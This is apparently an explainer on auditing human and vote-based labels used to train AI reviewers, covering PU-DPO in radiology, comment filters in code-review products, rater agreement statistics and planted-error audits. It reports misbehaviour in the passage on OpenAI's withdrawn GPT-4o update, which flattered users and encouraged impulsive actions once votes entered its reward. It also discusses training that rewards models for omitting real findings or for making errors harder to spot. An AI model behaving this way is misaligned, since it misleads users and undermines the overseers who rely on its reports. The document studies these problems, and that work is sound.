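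The corrected model also raised a few more false alarms for cardiomegaly. With 30% of mentions deleted, it correctly left out the finding for 87% of patients without it, compared with 91% for ordinary DPO. The value of α controls this trade-off. In the effusion test with 20% of mentions deleted, the true α was 0.5. Setting α to 0.4 lowered the detection rate to 69%, the same as ordinary DPO. Setting it to 0.6 raised the rate to 81% but lowered the share of correct omissions from 95% to 93%. The paper's main text calls guessing α low the safe choice, while its appendix recommends guessing slightly high. The better choice depends on whether missed findings or false alarms do more harm.

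Real omissions are harder to correct because they aren't random. The researchers counted how many unreported findings each model recovered on the test set labelled by five radiologists. PU-DPO recovered noticeably more cases of atelectasis than ordinary DPO but did no better on cardiomegaly, the disease with the most omissions. When they compared the X-rays of reported and unreported cases, they found a statistically significant difference for cardiomegaly (p = 0.016) but not for atelectasis or effusion. With only 20 unreported effusions, though, the test could easily have missed a difference for that disease. The researchers say the sample is too small to show that their method consistently improves results.

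For example, suppose 100 patients have a severe form of a disease and 100 have a mild form, and the records mention 90 of the severe cases and 30 of the mild ones. The overall mention rate is 60%, but three quarters of the reported cases are severe and seven eighths of the unreported ones are mild. The correction then mostly strengthens the reward for reporting severe cases, which the model probably reported anyway. Kobayashi and colleagues reduce this problem by treating subtypes, such as small left-sided effusions, separately. That doesn't help when the omission depends on something outside the image, such as why the doctor ordered the X-ray.

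Results on the much larger CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR test sets were more consistent. PU-DPO had a higher F1 than ordinary DPO in 17 of 18 combinations of model, collection and disease, and tied in the other. The average gain was about three points for atelectasis, one and a half for cardiomegaly and less than one for effusions. However, these tests use the original reports as the reference and include only findings that the reports confirmed or ruled out. They show that the correction makes models better at finding what radiologists report, but can't measure how many omitted findings it recovers.

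Race conditions are unlikely to all have the same chance of being reported. Reviewers probably mention the ones that are easy to see and overlook the ones spread across several files, so the reported cases don't represent the rest well.

### How code-review products use votes and edits

Code-review products have a different source of labels. Developers vote on the products' comments, reply to them, and either change the code or leave it alone. The companies describe several ways to use these reactions, mostly to reduce unwanted comments.

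Daksh, a co-founder of the code-review company Greptile, said in a December 2024 talk that the company had found about 19% of its bot's comments were good, 2% were incorrect, and the other 79% were true but of no interest to the developer. Instructing the bot to write fewer trivial comments also reduced the number of critical ones, and a language model's ratings of each comment's severity were nearly random. Greptile then built a filter that converts each new comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares it with the same team's earlier comments. The filter blocks a comment that closely resembles at least three downvoted ones, unless it also resembles three upvoted ones. Within two weeks, the share of comments that developers addressed before merging the code rose from 19% to over 55%.

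Such a filter works well for complaints about names like `tmp`, which are similar to each other and rarely matter. It is riskier for race conditions, because a true warning and a false alarm can use almost the same words. If a team votes down three false alarms about simultaneous requests, the filter may block the next warning even if it describes a real bug.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns reactions into written instructions for its code review product, Bugbot. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, the system proposes rules based on downvotes, developers' replies and human reviewers' comments about problems that Bugbot missed. It tests a proposed rule on new code changes before activating it, and turns it off if reactions become consistently negative. Reviewers' comments are useful because they can push Bugbot to report more, but they cover only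 bugs that a person noticed.

Zhao reports that developers resolved 52% of the bugs Bugbot identified when it left beta testing in July 2025, and 78% later. An AI judge decided whether the final code addressed each comment. Zhao treats the unresolved 48% at launch as false positives, but developers may also leave a real bug unfixed because they lack time or don't understand the warning. Labels based on whether developers fixed a bug can therefore mark correct findings as wrong.

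Atlassian trained a small language model to predict whether a comment will lead to a change in the code. Its labels came from more than 53,000 comments on the company's own projects, and a comment counted as successful if the code's author later changed the line it was attached to. The product posts only comments that score above a threshold. Between 40% and 45% of the posted comments now lead to a change, close to the 45% for comments by human reviewers at the company. Atlassian says that its earlier, simpler filters improved precision but missed more problems, and it gives no figure for how many problems the new model misses.

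This label can be wrong in both directions. An author may change the commented line for unrelated reasons, or may fix a race condition by adding a lock in another file and leave the commented line unchanged. The model's input is also only the comment, not the code, so it would give the same warning the same score whether or not a lock already protects the withdrawals.

According to their companies, all three products use filters or rules, not reinforcement learning. The reactions don't change the model that writes the comments, so a developer can remove a bad filter without retraining anything. But a filter can hide a class of findings from the programmer as effectively as training can. Even if programmers act on a higher share of the comments they see, the filter may have blocked comments about real defects, and none of the three companies describes checking for this.

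### How many good comments a filter removes

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did make such a measurement in *ConceptRM*. They worked with about 75,000 AI-written comments from a large internet company's code-review system, where developers could accept, reject or ignore each one. They trained a language model on these reactions to block low-quality comments, then tested it on 1,000 comments from the company and 1,000 about open-source projects. Experienced engineers had judged half of each set worth keeping.

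The filter caught 73% of the poor comments from the company and 78% of those about open-source projects, but it also blocked 34.8% and 39.2% of the good ones, respectively. Before this training, the same model had blocked only 12.8% and 9.8% of the good comments, though it caught less than a third of the poor ones. Part of the loss of good comments therefore comes from stricter filtering in general, but the trained filter also caught fewer poor comments than before for each good one it blocked.

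The most cautious version of cleaning the labels before training reduced the loss to 13.0% and 9.6%, and caught 48% and 42% of the poor comments. One version of the cleaning reclassified about 70% of the rejected comments as worth keeping. That figure overstates how often developers were wrong, because Yu and colleagues designed the procedure to lean towards keeping comments.

A filter with these error rates can still greatly improve the product's score. Suppose a bot writes 1,000 comments, of which 190 are good, the share that Greptile found. If the filter blocks 34.8% of the good comments and 73% of the poor ones, 124 good and 219 poor comments remain. The share of good comments rises from 19% to 36%, but 66 good comments are lost.

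The engineers in this study judged whether comments were useful as well as true. A comment about a harmless naming problem counted as poor if fixing it would take more effort than it was worth, so the blocked good comments were mostly ones worth acting on. But the researchers don't break the results down by type of defect, and the filter may have blocked comments about race conditions much more or less than 35% of the time.

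Meta has gone further and used developers' votes to train the model that writes the reviews. In *A Note on Code Quality Score*, Wong, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, with written criticisms, on AI reviews of about 1,500 code changes. They used the criticisms to train an AI judge. The judge scored new outputs to produce 8,400 preference pairs for DPO and also helped decide which comments developers would see.

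Training did not visibly reduce the share of reference issues the review model found, which was 8.1% before any training and 9.3% after imitation training and DPO. The filtering step, which combined the judge with hand-written rules, raised precision from 13% to 78% but reduced the share of reference issues found to 1.2%. Wong and colleagues had prioritized precision because developers cared more about valid comments than complete ones.

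The size of that loss is uncertain. The test set had only about 80 code changes with two to four issues each, so 1.2% is roughly two to four issues. Other AI models had suggested these issues, which concerned things like readability and duplicated code. The hand-written rules may have caused most of the loss. On a separate set of 200 reviews, half of them with a thumbs-up, the judge agreed with the developer's vote only 62% of the time, so it predicted the votes poorly.

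### When votes entered ChatGPT's reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that these votes sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

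A small calculation with invented numbers shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a review that contradicts a programmer's false claim 0.3 higher than one that accepts it, while a reward based on votes scores it 0.5 lower. If the developer gives votes a weight w, the combined gap is

0.3 − 0.5w

A policy that contradicted the programmer in half of its reviews before training would do so in 95% afterward if β = 0.1 and votes had no weight. With a vote weight of w = 0.4, it would do so in 73%, and with w = 0.8, in 27%. The main reward is the same in all three cases, and the votes weaken its effect well before they reverse it.

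Votes may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish results for a version without the votes, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed.

OpenAI's tests before release also failed to catch the sycophancy. The company tried the update on a small number of users and compared their votes, preferences and usage with those for the old model, and the results looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. Users who reward agreement during training will probably reward it in such a trial too, so a trial that relies on votes can't reveal an error in the votes. A developer who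 trains on votes needs a reference label from another source.

### What to check before using these labels

To check old reports, an auditor should sample items whose records don't mention the finding and have experts examine the X-rays or code. Suppose 100 of 10,000 old code reviews mention a race condition. The auditor tests 200 of the other 9,900 programs and finds race conditions in four, or 2%, which suggests about 198 unmentioned cases in all. Past reviewers would then have mentioned about 34% of the programs with race conditions (100 of 298), and using their reviews as preference labels would teach the model to leave race conditions out.

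The sample in this example is too small to pin down the mention rate. Four cases in 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.8% to 5%, which puts the mention rate between 17% and 56%. An auditor can narrow the range by testing more programs, preferably ones that handle simultaneous requests, as long as the calculation accounts for such programs being more likely to contain the bug. The auditor should also compare the severity of mentioned and unmentioned cases, because a large difference means a single correction won't work for both.

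To check user votes, engineers should judge a sample of downvoted and ignored comments without seeing how users reacted. They should decide whether each claim is true before deciding whether it was worth raising. The developer can reasonably use a downvote on a true but trivial comment about `tmp` as a label for priorities, but shouldn't train on a downvote on a confirmed race condition, because the user missed a real bug.

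The auditor needs to sample each class and severity of finding separately. Suppose 1,000 comments were downvoted, 950 about naming and 50 about race conditions. If 2% of the naming comments and 40% of the race-condition warnings describe real defects, 3.9% of all the downvotes are wrong. A random sample of 100 would include about five race-condition warnings, too few to reveal the high error rate in that class, so the auditor should check all 50.

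If a filter is already running, the audit needs to include the comments it blocked. Nobody can vote for a comment they never see, so a class of comments blocked by mistake gets no new upvotes that could bring it back. Keeping a record of blocked comments lets the auditor check them, and showing a small random share of them anyway gives developers a chance to correct the filter.

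## Checking raters against each other and against themselves

Having engineers recheck labels is expensive, so developers usually begin with checks that need no reference label. They compare raters with each other and with their own earlier answers. These checks expose carelessness, guessing and individual habits, but they can't reveal when all the raters miss the same kind of problem, such as race conditions.

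### Giving raters some of the same items

An auditor first assigns some items to several people, who must work separately. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, suggest three to five raters per output. They add that the assignments must connect the raters through shared items. If one office judges only banking code and another judges only games, the auditor can't tell whether the first office is harsher or the reviews it judges are worse. Having both offices judge some of the same items solves this, as long as those items include enough from each class of findings, since a random selection would contain very few race conditions.

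### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The percentage of items on which two raters agree can be misleading. Two people who each flag 1% of reviews at random will agree on 98% of them, because both leave almost everything unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement the two raters would reach if each kept the same overall flagging rate but flagged reviews at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels. On a numerical scale, it can weight large differences more heavily than small ones.

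A low agreement statistic can have several causes. The raters may be careless, the instructions vague or the items difficult, or people may disagree about priorities. The statistic can also be low because the scores bunch together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed news summary ratings that 15 trained raters made for OpenAI on a scale from 1 to 7. Two raters scoring the same summary for factual accuracy gave identical scores 68.5% of the time, yet a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily was only 0.50. Most raters gave 7 to most summaries, so much of the agreement could have been chance.

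### High agreement between raters who miss the same flaws

High values are easier to misread. Suppose two raters check 1,000 code reviews. Of these, 150 have an obvious flaw (such as a complaint about a nonexistent variable), 50 have a subtle one (such as leaving out a race condition), and 800 have none. Each rater independently flags 95% of the reviews with obvious flaws and 5% of the rest. The table shows the average result.

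| Reviews | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 with a plain flaw | 135.4 | 14.2 | 0.4 |
| 50 with a subtle flaw | 0.1 | 4.8 | 45.1 |
| 800 with no flaw | 2.0 | 76.0 | 722.0 |
| Total | 137.5 | 95.0 | 767.5 |

The raters agree on 90.5% of the reviews. Each flags 18.5%, so chance agreement is 0.185² + 0.815², or 69.8%, and kappa is about 0.68. Many developers would accept that kappa, even though each rater catches only 5% of the subtle flaws and about 45 of the 50 are in reviews that both raters passed.

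Better raters could even have a lower kappa. If two raters each independently caught half of the subtle flaws, kappa would fall to about 0.65, because they would often catch different ones.

Calculating kappa separately for each kind of flaw doesn't help either. The raters agree on 90.5% of reviews with plain flaws, and kappa is zero because their few errors are unrelated. Both figures are the same for reviews with subtle flaws. The two groups differ only in whether the raters are usually right, which agreement doesn't measure.

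### Showing raters the same item twice

Repeated items show whether a rater gives the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with a minimum of 15–20 repeats per person. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that people don't remember their answers. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate, since a rater who matches 16 of 20 earlier answers could have a true consistency of about 56% to 94%.

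Low self-consistency suggests that a rater is guessing, not paying attention, or judging by whatever they happened to notice. If raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, they are probably applying different standards, and clearer instructions may help. But a rater can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example by always mistaking valid warnings about race conditions for false alarms.

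### Swapping the order and looking for drift

Some repeats should show the two reviews in the opposite order. A rater who always clicks the left-hand review looks consistent when the order stays the same, but reverses every choice when it changes. Groups of raters can show a weaker form of this habit. They might choose the race-condition review 52% of the time when it is on the left and 32% when it is on the right. Showing each order equally often averages these to 42%, which still leaves the worked example's reward gap of −0.32.

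Drift is a change over time in how people rate. To measure it, an auditor can mix a fixed set of items into the work each week and compare the results. Results on ordinary items are ambiguous, because if raters flag a smaller share of reviews, they may have become careless or the model may have improved. The auditor should rotate several equivalent sets so that raters don't learn the items.

A fixed set of outputs reveals changes in the raters, but not errors they have missed from the start. It also won't reveal the problem Wen and colleagues found, in which raters caught fewer errors because training had made the model's errors harder to spot. To detect that, the auditor needs new outputs with reference labels.

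### Estimating error rates without the right answers

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method for estimating the correct labels and each rater's error rates together. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that they designed it for patients' recorded answers and that it has been a standard tool for crowdsourced labels ever since. For raters who flag flawed reviews, it works as follows:

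1. Guess the correct label for every review, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct. Calculate the share of reviews that are flawed, how often each rater flags flawed reviews, and how often each rater flags sound ones.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each review is flawed, given who flagged it and who didn't.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle. A review with a 75% chance of being flawed now counts as three quarters of a flawed review and one quarter of a sound one.

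Suppose that 20% of reviews are flawed. Rater A flags 95% of flawed reviews and 2% of sound ones, while B and C each flag 60% and 20%. If only A flags a review, step 3 compares two products:

- Flawed: 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0304
- Sound: 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0102

The review therefore has a 75% chance of being flawed, although two of the three raters passed it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when raters make different kinds of errors, as they do here. *AGORA* (2026) notes that the method needs many labels per item to produce stable estimates.

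The method also assumes, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out, that each rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. The second assumption fails when raters find the same flaws difficult.

Suppose three raters behave like the two in the table. With enough reviews, Dawid–Skene will estimate that 15% of reviews are flawed and that each rater catches 95% of the flawed ones. In fact, 20% are flawed and each rater catches 72.5% of them. The raters respond to reviews with subtle flaws exactly as they respond to sound ones, so the method groups the two together. If nobody flags a review, the method estimates the chance that it is flawed at about 1 in 39,000, when the real chance is about 1 in 17.

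Suppose a specialist replaces one of the raters, and catches 95% of both kinds of flaw while flagging 5% of sound reviews. The method will still estimate that 15% of reviews are flawed. It will count the specialist's correct reports of subtle flaws as false alarms, giving the specialist a false-alarm rate of 10.3%, about twice that of the other two raters. Checking how well the method fits the data won't reveal the mistake, because its estimates reproduce the raters' answers perfectly.

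Medical researchers have studied the same problem because they use this kind of model to evaluate diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, and fitted a model that assumed independent errors. The model overestimated the detection rates of the two linked tests, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by nearly 40 in extreme cases, and underestimated how common the disease was. Standard checks identified the linked pair only 10–12% of the time and wrongly suggested a link between the other two tests 50–65% of the time. Other models allow for linked errors, but Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe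 the usual ones as difficult to implement.

AI judges also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, and all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Dawid–Skene and another weighting method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. An auditor who suspects that the judges missed the same error therefore needs a reference from outside the panel, such as planted errors.

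### Adjusting for harsh and lenient raters

Exam boards have long had to deal with harsh and lenient markers, and psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, has produced models for them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied one, the many-facet Rasch model, to the summary ratings. For any two neighbouring scores on the scale, the model assumes that

ln(chance of the higher score / chance of the lower score) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

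Each summary has a quality, each criterion (such as coherence) has a difficulty, and each rater has a severity. A threshold reflects how readily a rater uses the higher of two scores, so a rater's thresholds together show whether they avoid the ends of the scale. If an average rater has an even chance of giving a summary the higher score, a rater with a severity of 1 gives it that score only 27% of the time.

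Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also tended to stay in the middle of the scale. In the raw averages, the T5 system produced the best AI summaries. After adjustment for these rater differences, two systems trained with human feedback ranked first, ahead of T5 and even the human-written summaries. However, no reference label shows that the adjusted order is more accurate. The researchers fitted the statistical model separately for each system, so the adjusted scores may not be fully comparable.

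An auditor can use the same approach to measure drift by estimating each rater's severity each week, though Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish didn't do this. Severity matters mainly when different people score different outputs. In a preference pair, a harsh rater marks down both reviews, so the difference between them stays roughly the same. The model also estimates each rater's severity relative to the other raters, so if all of them overlook race conditions, none will look lenient.

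### Inconsistent ratings in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues measured self-consistency in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for AI answers. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings from 100 people, who each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

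These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had the same prompt and the same answer. In the others, a different score may have been reasonable. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, which makes the overall figure hard to interpret. The PluriHarms count comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other.

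The closest matches are more convincing evidence that raters are inconsistent. One person in PRISM rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

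To study the effect on harm verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, which the researchers treated as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

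The paper's headline figures, 18.6% of verdicts flipped and a 13.2-point shift in mean ratings, are larger than the effects its appendix supports. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

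Some of the flips may also be due to chance. Li and colleagues chose many of the prompts because people were likely to disagree about them, and removing any half of the raters can flip a close vote. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would flip after removing a random half.

### Whether filtering removes errors or a minority view

The more consistent raters also judged prompts to be more harmful (a correlation of −0.65 between the inconsistency ratio and the average rating). Filtering out the less consistent raters therefore makes the labels stricter. That would be an improvement if those raters were guessing, but the ratio can't show that they were.

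Li and colleagues deliberately included mild and severe requests, and filtering by the ratio can penalise raters for telling them apart. Suppose one rater gives 80 to every prompt about weapons and 40 to every prompt about hacking. These ratings don't vary within a theme, so the ratio is zero. Another rater gives 20 to mild requests and 80 to severe ones, whatever the theme. If every theme has the same mix of requests, this rater's ratio is about 1. Filtering would keep the first rater and remove the second, who may have read the prompts more carefully.

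Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and other personal traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't target one demographic group. It could still remove a point of view, because people of any background can think a prompt about a dangerous topic is harmless. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. It would be safer to base the filter on repeated identical items and have the auditor check whether the removed raters hold a distinct view on the items they rate consistently.

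When raters judge findings of fact, filtering them by agreement can remove the people who are right. In the example with 1,000 reviews, the specialist who catches 95% of both kinds of flaw has a kappa of 0.59 with an ordinary rater, compared with 0.68 between two ordinary raters. A developer who dropped the rater with the lowest agreement would lose the only person who reliably finds subtle flaws. Testing the disputed reviews before removing anyone would show who was right.

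### A proposal to audit raters for strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest another reason raters might change together. People who label data for long periods under stressful conditions, or who read many prompts about abuse and self-harm, may begin to prefer answers that offer emotional support first and practical advice later. Because many raters work for the same vendors on similar schedules, they could shift in the same direction, and comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal the shift.

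The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but reports no results. Its evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the researchers acknowledge that little is known about people who compare model answers. The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content. Outsiders can't test this because companies hold the necessary records.

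An auditor could use those records to look for changes within a work session or across many raters at once. The hypothesis would be weaker if the changes disappeared after the auditor accounted for the topic, the model version and the rating instructions. An experiment comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions could test the cause more directly, though it would need ethical review.

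The planned pilot study examines models instead of raters. It would give 200 prompts, 50 about trauma and 50 about loneliness, to three versions of the open model Tulu 3, saved at successive stages of training. Software would then measure features such as how early each answer validates the user's feelings. The pilot can show whether these measurements are reliable and whether they differ between versions, but not that tired or distressed people caused a difference. This is partly because GPT-4o, not people, provided the preference ratings for the new comparisons in Tulu 3's training.

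Developers can test for ordinary fatigue more simply. They can place equivalent items with known race conditions at random points in each session, then compare how many of those bugs raters catch in the first hour and in the fourth.

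## Planting known errors to measure what raters miss

To find out how often raters overlook race conditions, an auditor can put race conditions into realistic programs and count how many the raters catch. Because the auditor knows where the bugs are, this test reveals errors that all the raters share, which comparing raters with each other can't reveal. The result depends on how closely the planted bugs resemble real ones, and an audit needs more planted bugs than one might expect.

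### How the audit works

The auditor first lists the classes of findings that would do the most harm if the model stopped reporting them. For the code-review model, these might be race conditions, missing permission checks and exposed passwords. For each class, the auditor adds bugs of that kind to real programs, for instance by deleting a lock. Each program comes with two reviews that differ only in whether they report the bug. The auditor mixes these pairs unannounced into the raters' normal work. As usual, raters choose a review and list the defects that each one misses. The auditor then calculates the detection rate for each class.

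The auditor also needs clean copies of the programs, with the lock still in place and one review that wrongly warns about a race condition. The false-alarm rate is the share of these copies on which a rater accepts the warning. A rater who believes every warning has a perfect detection rate, and only the clean copies show that this rater also accepts false warnings. When a bug is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most accepted warnings false. Suppose a model warns about race conditions in 1,000 programs, of which 50 have one, and raters accept 30% of the true warnings and 10% of the false ones. They will accept 15 true warnings and 95 false ones.

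The same pairs also show which review raters choose when they don't recognise the bug. The auditor needs this information to calculate the break-even detection rate. The developer should correct the labels on these pairs or leave the pairs out of the training data.

### Who plants the errors and how subtle they are

The person planting errors has to know the subject well enough to make a mistake that matters. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a radiology resident inserted up to seven errors into each of 100 reports, and board-certified radiologists then decided together which ones to keep. Without this check, a planted "error" that isn't wrong could count against a rater who correctly ignored it. The researchers kept 397 errors and added 20 reports without any. Twenty clean reports are too few to measure false alarms well, since a reader who raised none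 could still have a long-run false-alarm rate of up to about 16%.

Language models can also plant errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had models insert 357 errors into 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning, and software checked each edit before accepting it. The errors had three levels of severity. In mathematics, for example, a subtle error flipped the sign of a minor term, while a blatant one made the units impossible. The better AI reviewers caught more of the severe errors, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how obvious the errors were.

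If planted errors are too easy to find, every reviewer looks good. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers and had to replace the first set because AI models found them too easily. Litvak made some of the harder replacements by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's researchers paid contractors to edit ChatGPT's programming answers to add a subtle bug to each. To screen out easy bugs, they asked the contractors to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder to find. An auditor shouldn't keep only the bugs that the raters under test missed in a pilot, because that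 would make their detection rate look worse than it is.

### How raters recognise test items

Raters who suspect a test will probably check more carefully than usual, so the audit will overestimate how often they normally catch errors. Deleting a lock to plant an error may reveal the test by leaving behind an unused variable or a comment that mentions the lock. Test programs may also look older or shorter than the rest, and raters who work for the same vendor can tell each other which programs they suspect.

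Too many errors also reveal that an item is a test. Zubeldia and colleagues spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper to keep the number in each copy realistic. An auditor can likewise keep test items rare. If ten raters each judge 200 pairs a week and 2% of the pairs are tests, the auditor collects 40 judgements on test pairs a week, while each rater sees only about four of them.

McAleese and colleagues trained models to separate edited programs from untouched ones, to check whether their contractors' edits were easy to spot. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no simple traces. Larger models did better, but they may have done so by finding the bugs. A simpler check is to ask a programmer to pick out the edited programs from a mixed set and explain each guess. An explanation like "this comment describes a lock that isn't there" points to a flaw in the test,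 while "two withdrawals can overlap" only shows that the programmer found the bug.

An auditor can also use planted errors to test whether something on the rating screen changes how carefully people look. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), people reviewed short Python files with planted faults. Some saw a label saying an AI tool had written a passage, and others saw the same passage without the label. The researchers invented the tool's name so that opinions about real products wouldn't affect the results.

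### How planted errors differ from natural ones

McAleese and colleagues compared the inserted bugs with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. But the ChatGPT bugs in the comparison were an unusually easy sample, because a rater had already caught each one. Neither set gives the detection rate for ordinary work, which also contains bugs that nobody has found.

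Even within a class of bugs, the mix of easy and hard ones can change the measured detection rate. Suppose an auditor plants 20 race conditions that each fit inside one function and 20 that span several files. Raters catch ten of the first kind and two of the second, or 30% overall. If four fifths of the race conditions in real programs span several files, the detection rate in ordinary work is 18%. Auditors can get more realistic bugs by undoing old bug fixes, which restores mistakes that programmers really made, although only ones that somebody eventually noticed.

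The mix of error types also matters if the auditor reports a single average. Litvak sampled errors evenly across types and doesn't know how common each type is in real papers. He considers estimating this from the detection rates. For example, if reviewers catch 10% of one type, there are probably ten times as many errors of that type as they report. He points out that this doesn't work for types that no reviewer catches.

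### How many planted errors an audit needs

Suppose raters catch 12 of 40 planted race conditions. The estimated detection rate is 30%, but chance alone could make it differ considerably from the true rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate a plausible range. For an observed rate p among n bugs, its limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 40, the range is about 18% to 45%.

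The break-even detection rate in the worked example is one third, so this audit doesn't show whether training will reward or punish reports of race conditions. With β = 0.1, a model that initially reported the bug in half of its reviews would end up reporting it in about 2% of them if the detection rate were 18%, and in about 94% if it were 45%.

| Planted | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval | Compared with one third |
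|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 30% | 18–45% | Unclear |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 22–40% | Unclear |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 13–29% | Below |
| 800 | 240 | 30% | 27–33% | Just below |

If raters catch only 20% of planted bugs, a hundred bugs are enough to show that they fall below the break-even rate of one third, but the auditor needs about 800 if they catch 30%. Treating any class of bug near the break-even rate as unsafe and improving the rating task is probably more sensible than planting hundreds more bugs.

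The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent. If ten raters judge four bugs each, and results from the same rater have a correlation of 0.2, the 40 judgements carry about as much information as 25 independent ones. The interval then widens to about 16–50%. Repeated judgements of the same bug cause a similar problem. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) lists 90 judgements for each type of error, but these come from three runs, so there appear to be only 30 different errors of each type. Zubeldia and colleagues resample whole papers when they calculate their intervals, to allow for errors in the same paper being related.

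### Detection rates by class in recent audits

Most recent planted-error studies test AI reviewers. Their figures show how much an average can hide, but not how well human raters would do. The table gives the share of errors that three systems, all with detailed instructions, caught in the astrophysics papers from Zubeldia and colleagues. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Skepthical is the researchers' own reviewer.

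| Reviewer | Citations | Numerical results | Mathematics | General issues | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Code caught the same share of errors overall, but GPT-5.5 caught more of the general problems and Claude Code more of the numerical errors. With roughly 45 errors in each class, most of these figures have a margin of error of 8 to 16 percentage points. Even so, GPT-5.5 clearly caught a smaller share of citation errors than of the other classes. In the machine-learning papers it caught 58% of citation errors, perhaps because its training covered that literature better.

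Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did so in the astrophysics test, whereas Skepthical has to read them. Human raters may also skip a check when it is optional. If the screen offers a button that runs a test of simultaneous withdrawals, a developer should either measure how often raters press it or make the test run automatically.

The clean copies also showed large differences between classes. In the stronger systems' reviews, 30% of the mathematical criticisms in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of the general ones. These percentages are shares of all the criticisms the systems made, not of the clean papers that received a false one. Three language models decided whether each review had found a planted error, and the researchers checked these decisions against a human's for only one paper.

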